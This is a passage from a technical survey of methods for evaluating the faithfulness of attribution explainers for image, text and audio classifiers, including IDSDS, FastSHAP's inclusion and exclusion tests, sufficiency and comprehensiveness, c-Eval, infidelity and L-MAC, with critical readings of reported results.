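Jethani and colleagues also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose selector is trained with a predictor like EVAL-X. On digits, the pixels it selected gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X, which shows that the pixels themselves carry information about the class. Two radiologists also ranked four explainers' selections on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time. Their ranking suggests that its selections are plausible to experts.

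LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM have no selector trained on this kind of score, so the scoring does not push them to develop a code. But the example shows that testing them safely requires training masks that do not depend on the picture.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, use such masks to train one network that can serve for every explainer:

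1. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid of patches.
2. Continue training an existing classifier for 30 rounds, with one randomly chosen patch set to zero in half of the pictures.
3. For each test picture, delete each of the 16 patches in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
4. Add up the map's importance numbers within each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all test pictures.

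In symbols, the in-domain single-deletion score for $N$ pictures is

$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Bigl(\bigl\langle A(x_n)_{p}\bigr\rangle,\ \bigl\langle f(x_n)-f(x_n^{p})\bigr\rangle\Bigr),$$

where $A(x_n)_p$ is the total importance in patch $p$, $x_n^p$ is the picture without that patch, and $r$ is the rank correlation over the patches. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

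The test pictures have the same kind of damage as the training pictures, in the same proportions. The position of the hole gives no information about the class, because it is random in training and each patch is removed in turn in testing. The maps also come from the same network that is being tested, unlike in ROAR.

The extra training takes about seven hours for a ResNet50 and changes the network only moderately. Accuracy on intact pictures rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. The probability of the correct class shifted by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between an ordinary ResNet50 and a VGG16. On pictures missing the patch whose removal does the most damage, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so the network learned to cope better with missing patches. A map's score still describes the retrained network, and applies to the original only to the extent that the two behave alike.

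Hesse and colleagues compared their score with two tests on the original ResNet50. One removes pixels step by step, and the other deletes one patch at a time. Higher is better in every column:

| Explainer | Step by step, original network | One patch, original network | One patch, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
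| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |

Grad-CAM leads clearly on the original network but falls just behind Integrated Gradients after the extra training. Part of its lead in the older tests may come from the network's response to unfamiliar pictures. However, the new gap is only 0.019, and Hesse and colleagues found that coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's do slightly better with fewer, larger patches, so it is safer to call the two methods roughly equal. The correlations are also low, with the best reaching only 0.255.

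The replacement value matters much less here than it did for Picard and colleagues. Hesse and colleagues repeated the training and testing with two alternatives to zeros, and the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 for random noise and 0.96 for a blur. They tried only these three values, but the result suggests that much of the usual instability comes from testing networks on replacement values that were not in their training data.

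### Comparing different networks

Ordinary deletion curves are a poor way to compare two networks that differ in confidence. A rank correlation within each image avoids this problem, because multiplying all the drops in confidence by the same factor doesn't change their order.

Most explainers scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet50, and lower on a vision transformer. Their scores also fell as ResNets became deeper or wider. More accurate networks tended to have less accurate maps. Grad-CAM and a close relative did best on the networks that were easiest to explain, while Integrated Gradients did best on the harder ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's focus on the last layer is enough for a simple network but misses too much in a complicated one.

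BagNet, a network that classifies small regions separately and combines the results, scored 0.797 with its built-in map. The test suits BagNet unusually well because deleting a patch mostly removes just that patch's contribution. Hesse and colleagues also report that maps computed from logits score higher than maps computed from probabilities, but their test measures falls in logits, so this result partly follows from the test's design.

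Deleting one patch at a time misses evidence that appears twice. If a picture shows two dogs in separate patches and either is enough for the class "dog", deleting one changes nothing, so the test gives both dogs no importance. Shapley values would give each dog half the credit. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a necessary simplification. Their 23 explainers did not include LIME or Kernel SHAP, which is unfortunate because the two-dog case would probably lower SHAP's score in particular.

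### Training for steadier rankings

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, also train the classifier on damaged pictures before the test, but they want a ranking that changes less from picture to picture. They trained ResNet50 networks on five datasets, including cars, birds and medical images. They trained some networks on masked or blurred pictures alongside the normal ones. Some also used focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to easy pictures, which curbs overconfidence. They compared twelve explainers using eight scores.

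With both changes, Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement between pictures, rose by 0.067 on average. The gain was 0.111 among explainers that alter the input, such as RISE, and almost zero among those that pass gradients backwards. Individual results varied widely. On the car pictures, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. In a deletion test of four explainers on bird photographs, RISE came first for about 60% of the pictures with the ordinary network and for more than 80% with the new one. A steadier ranking would let researchers test fewer pictures, which would save a lot of time with slow explainers.

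The new network was less accurate on intact bird photographs, at 73.9% against 76.6%. Gomez and Mouchère also derived its training masks from the network's own activations, so the masks depended on the content of each picture. The network could therefore have learned to infer the class from the shape of the masked area, which would make rankings more consistent without making them more accurate. Training with random masks, as in the in-domain test, would rule this out.

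## Scoring only the features an explainer keeps

A network trained on randomly masked pictures can classify a picture from any part of it, so researchers can use it to score both the parts an explainer selects and the parts left over. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) compared eight explainers this way, including versions of Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM. The top explainer differed depending on whether the selected parts were kept or removed.

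### FastSHAP

Kernel SHAP solves a separate regression for every picture, while FastSHAP trains one network that outputs the Shapley values of any picture directly. At each training step, this network assigns a value $\phi_i$ to every superpixel. The program then draws a random set $S$ of visible superpixels, using the Shapley weights, and penalises the same squared error as Kernel SHAP:

$$\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 .$$

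Training FastSHAP on CIFAR-10 took 694 minutes. It then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, compared with 0.38 for Grad-CAM and 454 for Kernel SHAP. Counting training time, FastSHAP becomes faster than Kernel SHAP after about 1,500 images.

The scores $v(S)$ come from a surrogate, a copy of the classifier trained to reproduce the original's output from masked pictures. Jethani and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP both with this surrogate and in the usual way, which sets the hidden superpixels to zero.

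The test has five steps:

1. Train another network, the evaluator, to reproduce the original classifier's output when random parts of the picture are hidden.
2. Record the original classifier's top class for each of 1,000 pictures.
3. Rank the superpixels of a 14 × 14 grid by each explainer's map. For maps with finer detail, add up the importance within each superpixel.
4. Keep a growing share of the top superpixels and record how often the evaluator returns the recorded class. The area under this curve is the inclusion AUC, and higher is better.
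5. Remove a growing share of the top superpixels instead. This gives the exclusion AUC, and lower is better.

These are insertion and deletion with top-1 accuracy in place of the class probability. Imagenette, the other dataset, contains ten ImageNet classes. The 95% confidence intervals reach at most 0.02 to either side of these figures:

| Explainer | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
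|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | **0.42** | 0.78 | **0.51** | 0.79 |
| Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | **0.86** | 0.61 | **0.82** |
| Kernel SHAP, zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On both datasets, FastSHAP is best on exclusion and Kernel SHAP with the surrogate is best on inclusion. Grad-CAM beats both versions of Kernel SHAP on exclusion and loses to both on inclusion.

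FastSHAP and Kernel SHAP with the surrogate estimate the same Shapley values, so their maps would be identical if both were exact. The split between them must therefore come from estimation errors. Jethani and colleagues describe Kernel SHAP's maps as noisy. Noise may help on inclusion and hurt on exclusion, because the evaluator can infer the rest of a picture from scattered pieces, much as the retrained networks did in Song and colleagues' test of ROAR.

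The symmetric relevance gain, here the inclusion AUC minus the exclusion AUC, should remove much of this effect. On this measure, FastSHAP leads on both datasets, with 0.36 and 0.28. Kernel SHAP with the surrogate scores 0.32 and 0.21, Grad-CAM 0.24 and 0.22, and ordinary Kernel SHAP 0.14 and 0.09. SmoothGrad scores 0.02 and 0.01, barely better than chance.

The two versions of Kernel SHAP differ only in how they treat hidden superpixels, so comparing them shows how much an explainer gains by treating them as the test does. Using the surrogate, which, like the evaluator, was trained on masked images, raises the difference between the areas by 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on Imagenette. FastSHAP also has this advantage, but Grad-CAM does not.

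The evaluator learns to predict the original classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. Unlike ROAR, the test therefore gives a correct map a good score even when the classifier relies on a feature that is useless for predicting the true labels. It shares ROAR's limitation that it cannot show which of two identical features the classifier used.

The training masks may also be flawed. Jethani and colleagues write that every subset of features was equally likely. With 196 superpixels, nearly all such subsets keep between 40% and 60% of the picture. The evaluator would then have had almost no training on pictures reduced to their top-ranked 10%, where an inclusion test should best separate good maps from bad ones.

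An appendix repeats the comparison with log-odds, which measure confidence, in place of accuracy. On Imagenette exclusion, FastSHAP narrowly leads Grad-CAM by accuracy but narrowly trails it by log-odds (7.98 against 7.77). The confidence intervals overlap both times, so the two are practically tied there. The log-odds figures need some caution because every explainer has a higher area for exclusion than for inclusion. If both columns were on the same scale, each explainer's ranking would do worse than the same ranking reversed.

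### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Inclusion and exclusion have counterparts for a single selection of features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, defined them for passages that a model gives as the reasons for its answer. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class, $x_R$ the input with only the selected features $R$, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them. Then

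$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

Sufficiency is how much the score drops when only the selected features are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much it drops when they are removed. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

Suppose a recording contains two barks, and a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if it hears at least one of them and 0.1 if it hears neither. Selecting only the first bark gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, because that bark alone keeps the score at 0.9. The comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst value here, because the second bark keeps the score at 0.9 when the first is gone. The selection is enough for the decision but leaves out half the evidence. Now suppose another classifier needs both barks to reach 0.9:

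| Selection | Sufficiency, either bark enough | Comprehensiveness, either bark enough | Sufficiency, both barks needed | Comprehensiveness, both barks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bark | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both barks | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

SHAP gives each bark 0.4 for either classifier, and so does LIME when its weights are close to equal. A listener therefore cannot tell from their maps whether one bark would have been enough, but can find out with a sufficiency test.

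People's annotations have the same gap. DeYoung and colleagues note that the passages people mark are usually enough to justify an answer but may not include all the evidence for it. They collected more complete annotations for some of their datasets.

Sufficiency corresponds to one point on the insertion curve, and comprehensiveness to one point on the deletion curve. If the measures and curves use the same replacement value, the insertion curve's height at the size of the selection is $s(x)$ minus the sufficiency, and the deletion curve's height is $s(x)$ minus the comprehensiveness. Each AUC averages its curve's height over all sizes, so a map that scores better at one size can still have the worse AUC.

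Sufficiency is negative when the selection alone scores higher than the whole input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, argue that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM can all produce such selections, because they rank features by their support for one class and leave out evidence against it. In their hypothetical example, a classifier uses a hospital note to predict a 55% chance that a patient will be readmitted. If the selection omits "denies" from "denies chest pain", the prediction rises to 80%. Its sufficiency is −0.25, which counts as better than the 0 of a selection that preserves the original 55%, even though it misleads the reader about the classifier's confidence. Using the absolute value of sufficiency would remove this advantage.

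Both measures also depend on how a model handles partial inputs, which a developer can change without affecting its outputs for complete ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that distinguishes partial inputs from complete ones and adjusts the model's output accordingly. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of a random selection from 0.05 to 0.65, about four times LIME's original score. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

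### Counting unchanged predictions

Retained-input agreement counts the predictions that stay the same when only the selected features are kept, which makes it a yes-or-no version of sufficiency. The inclusion AUC in the FastSHAP comparison averages this count over all selection sizes, except that the evaluator classifies the masked images and its predictions are checked against the original classifier's. Studies of sound classifiers on ESC-50, a collection of environmental recordings, also report the count.

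The count is easier to interpret than a drop in probability when people act only on the predicted class. It also makes it easier to compare networks that differ in confidence, because doubling all of a network's logits changes its sufficiency scores but never its predicted class.

The drawback is that very different cases look the same. If a selection lowers a picture's class score from 0.99 to 0.35 and the next class gets 0.30, the predicted class stays the same. If the score in a two-class network falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the predicted class changes. Sufficiency, the drop in class score, is 0.64 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so it ranks them in the opposite order.

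Agreement can be above zero even when a selection keeps nothing, because a classifier assigns some class even to an empty picture. If that class is "truck" and a tenth of the test pictures are trucks, the empty selection scores 10%. Small samples also add noise, and an agreement of 72% on 100 pictures has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. A random selection of the same number of features, tested on the same pictures, is a fairer comparison than zero.

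### Why explainers must keep equal amounts

A selection that keeps the whole picture has perfect agreement and a sufficiency of 0. Its comprehensiveness is usually high too, because removing the selection leaves an empty picture, which usually gets a very low score. All three measures tend to improve as the selection grows, so they can be used to compare explainers only on selections of the same size.

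Papers can break this rule by accident. LIME's usual display of five superpixels out of 100 covers about 5% of a picture, while a Grad-CAM heat map cut off at half its maximum may cover much more. If the classifier then predicts the same class more often from the Grad-CAM region, the larger area may be the only reason. Taking the same share of top-ranked features from each map or testing every size, as in the FastSHAP comparison, solves most of the problem.

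In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a less visible version of this problem in tests of language models. These tests keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, which runs from 0 to 1, and blank it otherwise. The expected number of words kept is therefore the sum of the scores, so the tests keep more text when an explainer gives every word a high score.

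On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average. Grad-ELLM, an explainer that Huang and Chan propose, kept 62, and the other six explainers kept between 8 and 21. On the original sufficiency-style test, where higher is better, Grad-ELLM scored 0.138, the random scores 0.132, and the best of the other six 0.089.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

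$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi ,$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ the score of word $i$. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 and leaves their order unchanged. Every explainer then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

When every method keeps the same amount of the input, random scores fall to last place on sufficiency for both language models, averaged over five datasets. Grad-ELLM ranks seventh of nine on sufficiency and first on comprehensiveness for both models, so the results for keeping and removing features still differ after the correction.

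Grad-ELLM's first places are weak evidence, though. On one model, its lead comes from a single dataset whose scores are several times larger than the rest, and without that dataset it would come fourth. On the other model, it gets 0.520, while random scores get 0.499. Huang and Chan also used Grad-ELLM's results on each dataset to choose how many of the model's layers it combines, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

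### c-Eval

Sufficiency removes everything outside the selection. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explainers via Perturbation*, instead look for the smallest change outside the selection that makes the classifier change its answer. If $e$ is the selection and $\delta_i$ the change to pixel $i$, their score c-Eval is

$$c(e)=\min_{\delta}\sum_i\delta_i^2\quad\text{such that }\delta_i=0\text{ for }i\in e\text{ and the predicted class changes.}$$

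A higher score is better because it means that fixing the selected pixels makes the decision harder to change. Selecting the whole picture gives an infinite score, since no pixel is left to change, and adding pixels to a selection can never lower its score. Vu and colleagues therefore compare selections of similar size and divide each score by $c(\varnothing)$, the smallest change needed to alter the decision when every pixel is free to change.

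The ratio rises with the share of pixels an explainer keeps, even when every pixel is equally important. In a linear classifier with equal weights, keeping a share $r$ of the pixels gives a ratio of $1/(1-r)$, whichever pixels they are. Keeping 20% gives 1.25 and keeping 30% gives 1.43.

Vu and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, the method on which Deep SHAP builds, on a VGG19 classifier using 700 object photographs from Caltech101. They divided each picture into segments. For explainers that work pixel by pixel, they added up the pixel values within each segment. They then took the top segments until these covered about 20% of the picture. SHAP scored higher than LIME, and DeepLIFT scored lowest.

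DeepLIFT's result may be unfair because Vu and colleagues did not calibrate its reference picture for colour photographs. They also treat the ranking as support for c-Eval because it agrees with earlier experiments, some of which measured people's preferences. Agreement with those experiments is evidence of plausibility but only weak evidence of faithfulness.

The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so the scores come from two standard gradient-based attacks. An attack finds a change that works, but not necessarily the smallest one, so a high score may only mean that the attack missed a smaller change. On Caltech101, the two attacks gave noticeably different averages and distributions, and Vu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of attack may matter.

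c-Eval can credit features that deletion to black misses, such as the black gap at the top of a handwritten 4, which SHAP marked. c-Eval also considers turning those pixels white, which would close the gap and make another digit.

It also rewards maps of sensitivity, while deletion rewards maps of contribution. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, ignoring limits on pixel values,

$$\frac{c(e)}{c(\varnothing)}=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\sum_{i\notin e}w_i^2},$$

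so the best selection contains the features with the largest weights, whatever their values in the input. In the earlier classifier $f=x_1+2x_2$, keeping $x_2$ gives a ratio of 5 and keeping $x_1$ gives 1.25. At the input (0.9, 0.5), a SHAP map computed with a replacement value of 0.5 would correctly select $x_1$ and do badly on c-Eval.

### Infidelity, and why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask what such conflicts mean. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they consider infidelity, which treats the importance numbers $\phi$ as predictions of how much the score will change:

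$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in the score that the map predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. Doubling every number in a correct map makes infidelity worse but leaves the other two measures unchanged, because they use only the selected features.

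Shanklin and colleagues construct a classifier with four features and a score of 20 for the full input. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compute infidelity from these single removals, and the other two measures from each map's top two features:

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
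|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map scores best on one of the three measures, and any two measures rank two of the maps in opposite orders. The measures conflict because features interact, even though adding a feature never lowers the classifier's score. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone leaves the score high, so each looks unimportant, but removing both lowers it from 20 to 1. If the features did not interact, a map of how much the score falls when each feature is removed alone would come first, or tie for first, on all three measures.

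To locate such differences, Shanklin and colleagues divide a measure into three components: the comparisons it makes, its assessment of the classifier's response, and the way it aggregates the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, including these five:

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | squared gap between predicted and actual fall | average |
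| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features removed, all the same size | actual fall, paired with the set's total importance | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selection removed | size of the fall | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | only the selection kept | size of the fall | one comparison |
| Insertion AUC | top features restored, at many sizes | height of the score | average |

They conclude that faithfulness is only partly defined. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a map with two bright patches does not specify which behaviour it describes. A reader may take it to mean that the patches are enough for the prediction, that the prediction depends on them, or that the score will fall by a certain amount without them. Each measure tests one of these readings. Because the measures define different quantities, better instruments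 would not remove the disagreements between them.

Shanklin and colleagues' argument is convincing for the measures they rewrite, but the agreement on what accuracy means comes partly from which measures they selected. Their framework includes only tests that judge a fixed model by its scores on altered inputs. This excludes ROAR, which trains new models, and c-Eval, whose attack uses the model to choose the inputs. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the network's internal steps would disagree about more than the questions the framework leaves open. Shanklin and colleagues also don't settle whether a replacement value is part of a measure's definition or only a way to compute it.

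They name three kinds of reasons that can justify a choice of measure. Explanatory reasons concern the form of the explanation and the question it answers. Institutional reasons come from rules about what the explanation must disclose, and normative reasons come from the purposes it serves.

The case study is the notice US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, taking the replacement values from an approved applicant's profile. All three kinds of reasons for choosing a profile favour one close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, the official guidance gives a similar comparison as an example, and applicants need to learn where they fell short. The researchers' procedure allows such a profile, but their published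 example uses a much stronger applicant's.

How to treat interactions remains unclear in this setting. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either part of the combination would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one of them would not change the score, so the notice would list neither.

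## Explainers trained on the score, in sound and in images

Researchers can include a faithfulness score in an explainer's training objective, so that it learns to produce maps that score well. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) did this for sound with L-MAC, an explainer that selects part of a recording. On ESC-50, a dataset of environmental sounds, L-MAC's selection made the classifier more confident in 36.25% of recordings, compared with 8.50% for Grad-CAM and 0.00% for SHAP. Part of this gap arises because L-MAC trains on nearly the same quantities as the test measures, and part probably comes from how the comparison used the SHAP maps.

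### How L-MAC learns a mask

L-MAC leaves the classifier as it is and trains a second network, the decoder, alongside it:

1. Compute the recording's spectrogram and run the classifier on it.
2. Feed the classifier's four deepest internal representations to the decoder, which outputs a mask $M$ with a 1 for each point of the spectrogram to keep and a 0 for the rest.
3. Run the classifier on the kept part and, separately, on everything else.
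4. Adjust the decoder so that the kept part gets a high probability for the class the classifier originally predicted, and the rest gets a low one.

With $s_{\text{in}}$ for the probability of that class on the kept part and $s_{\text{out}}$ for its probability on the rest, the decoder minimises

$$-\lambda_{\text{in}}\log s_{\text{in}}+\lambda_{\text{out}}\log s_{\text{out}}+\lambda_s\lVert M\rVert_1 .$$

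The $\lambda$s are weights, and the last term sums the mask's values. Without it, a mask that keeps everything would do well on the other two terms. Paissan and colleagues say in their slides on the method that this term is meant to avoid trivial solutions.

The class in the formula is the classifier's own prediction, right or wrong, so the decoder also learns to explain mistakes. The classifier uses a compressed spectrogram called a mel spectrogram, but the mask applies to an ordinary one, which can be turned back into sound so that a user can listen to the kept part.

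### Five scores and one loss

The comparison uses five scores. Let $s$ be the class probability for the whole recording. For one recording, they are:

| Score | Value | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Average Increase | 1 if $s_{\text{in}}>s$, otherwise 0 | higher |
| Average Drop | $\max(0,\,s-s_{\text{in}})/s$ | lower |
| Average Gain | $\max(0,\,s_{\text{in}}-s)/(1-s)$ | higher |
| Faithfulness on Spectra | $s-s_{\text{out}}$ | higher |
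| Input Fidelity | 1 if the kept part gets the same predicted class, otherwise 0 | higher |

Papers average each score over all recordings and multiply the first three by 100. Input Fidelity is the same measure as retained-input agreement, and Faithfulness on Spectra is the same as comprehensiveness. Paissan and colleagues say Faithfulness on Spectra uses logits, but all their values are below 1, so they probably used probabilities.

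Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 for a recording, 0.8 for the part the explainer keeps and 0.1 for the rest. The recording counts as an increase, its drop is 0, its gain is 0.2/0.4 or 50%, and its Faithfulness on Spectra is 0.5. If the kept part had also received 0.6, the increase and the gain would be 0. Increase and gain therefore reward selections for leaving out evidence against the class, a flaw they share with sufficiency.

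Minimising L-MAC's loss improves almost every metric on the list. The first term raises $s_{\text{in}}$, which improves Average Increase, Average Drop, Average Gain and, in most cases, Input Fidelity. The second term lowers $s_{\text{out}}$, which improves Faithfulness on Spectra. Grad-CAM and SHAP compute other quantities and are not optimised for these scores. However, L-MAC has to generalise, because Paissan and colleagues trained the decoder on three of the dataset's five parts and tested it on the other two.

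### Results on ESC-50

The classifier was CNN14, a convolutional network, and both training and testing added background noise to the recordings. These are the results for masks on the ordinary spectrogram:

| Explainer | Average Increase | Average Drop | Average Gain | Faithfulness on Spectra | Input Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 36.25 | 1.15 | 23.50 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.50 | 10.11 | 1.47 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
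| Listen-to-Interpret, threshold 0.2 | 1.63 | 12.78 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Listen-to-Interpret, threshold 0.8 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 15.45 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| SHAP | 0.00 | 15.79 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

L-MAC leads in every column, but its lead over Grad-CAM ranges from enormous on Average Increase to small on Faithfulness on Spectra.

The absolute values in the first test look too low by a factor of about two. Paissan and colleagues also report the maps' complexity, which measures how widely the importance spreads over the spectrogram. It is 5.24 for SHAP and 5.11 for Integrated Gradients in the first test, and 10.58 and 10.22 in a second test on mixtures of two recordings. A change of background sound should not halve the complexity of every map, so an averaging error in the first test seems likely. L-MAC's Input Fidelity in that test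 would then be about 0.84 instead of 0.42, close to its 0.81 on the mixtures. The ranking would stay the same.

### Why the best drop can come with the worst fidelity

*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022), an earlier explainer for sound, first learns a dictionary of sound patterns from the training recordings. It then trains a network to predict, from the classifier's hidden layers, when each pattern is active. The network has to rebuild the spectrogram from the patterns and imitate the classifier's answer. A pattern's relevance to the predicted class is its contribution to the imitated answer divided by the largest contribution of any pattern, ignoring signs. The explanation contains the patterns whose relevance exceeds a threshold.

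At a threshold of 0.8, Listen-to-Interpret has an Average Drop of 3.21, the best result outside the L-MAC family and better than two of L-MAC's own variants. Its Input Fidelity of 0.02 is the worst in the table. Taken literally, these figures mean that the class probability hardly fell in most recordings, yet another class overtook it in 98% of them. This could happen only if the top classes were almost tied in nearly every recording to begin with.

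Empty explanations are a more likely cause. If the largest contribution counts against the class, its relevance is −1, and every pattern that supports the class may fall below the 0.8 threshold, leaving the explanation empty. If the software then assigns zero to each score, that recording gets the best possible Average Drop and the worst possible Input Fidelity. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 also lowers average complexity from 5.50 to 0.98, as expected if more recordings contributed zeros. Comparisons of Average Drop are therefore reliable only alongside a count of empty explanations.

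### How a SHAP map becomes a mask

All five scores need a mask. L-MAC produces one directly, but the importance numbers from Grad-CAM and SHAP need converting, and Paissan and colleagues do not specify how they did it. The average value of each mask, which they report for some further tests, gives a clue. These results are for ESC-50 with added white noise:

| Explainer | Average mask value | Average Increase | Average Drop | Faithfulness on Spectra | Input Fidelity |
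|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 0.06 | 83.62 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 8.87 | 20.88 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.75 | 25.60 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.004 | 0.12 | 26.34 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Keep everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 1 |

An average of 0.004 could mean that SHAP's mask kept 0.4% of the spectrogram and silenced the rest. It could also mean that the importance values directly scaled the volume of each part, with most values close to zero. The complexity figures favour the second reading. A yes-or-no mask a fifteenth the size of L-MAC's should have a complexity of about 7.3, but SHAP's is 10.40, slightly above L-MAC's 10.03. This evidence is not conclusive because the complexity may describe the map before its conversion.

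If the importance numbers did scale the volume of each part, the classifier received SHAP's selection at an average of 0.4% of the original amplitude, or 48 decibels quieter. A classifier may well fail on a recording this quiet even if SHAP ranked every part correctly. Taking the square root of each importance number would turn a weight of 0.01 into 0.1, raising that part's amplitude tenfold without changing the ranking.

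Under either reading, SHAP's near-zero scores are weak evidence of how well it ranks points. The part it kept contained almost nothing, so removing that part left almost the whole recording and could hardly lower the score. Keeping the top 6% of points from every map would have been a fairer test.

L-MAC did better than Grad-CAM even though Grad-CAM's mask was three times larger, so mask size does not explain the lead. In white noise, removing L-MAC's selection lowered the class score by 0.33, almost as much as removing the entire recording, so the score clearly depends on something in that small selection.

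It is less clear evidence of what produced the original decision. White noise contains every frequency at every moment, so a mask can cut almost any spectrogram out of it. The decoder also takes input from layers that contain much of the classifier's answer, so it could shape the noise into a sound of the predicted class instead of finding the evidence that produced the prediction. The classifier was right on only 38.6% of these recordings, while L-MAC's masks raised its confidence on 83.62%. The masks therefore raised its confidence in a wrong answer on at least 45% of the recordings. This could happen because a mask correctly isolated the evidence behind the mistake or because it created new evidence.

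### Checks on L-MAC

Paissan and colleagues ran a ROAR test, in which accuracy fell faster when they removed the points L-MAC ranked highest than when they removed random ones. They also randomized the weights of the classifier's layers, starting from the last. L-MAC's maps soon changed, while Grad-CAM's stayed practically the same. This is worrying for Grad-CAM on this network but weak evidence for L-MAC, because L-MAC's decoder takes its input from those layers and would respond to scrambled input anyway.

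On a second dataset, UrbanSound8K, L-MAC again came first in the test with ordinary background noise. Its Average Increase was 19.09, against 7.68 for Grad-CAM and 0.10 for SHAP, and its Input Fidelity was 0.46, against 0.39 and 0.06. Grad-CAM beat L-MAC on some measures in other conditions. With added speech, Grad-CAM had the better Input Fidelity (0.91 against 0.86) and the better Average Drop (7.16 against 9.91). With white noise, it had the better Average Increase (37.37 against 31.62). Grad-CAM's masks averaged 0.61 in both conditions, while L-MAC's averaged 0.26 with speech and 0.39 with white noise, so Grad-CAM may have caught up simply by keeping more of the recording.

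Another study of ESC-50 shows how much depends on the choice of score. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, scored 400 recordings with a different classifier:

| Explainer | Input Fidelity | Faithfulness on Spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelet attribution, smoothed | 0.718 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.517 | 0.137 |
| Saliency | 0.253 | 0.166 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.220 | 0.207 |
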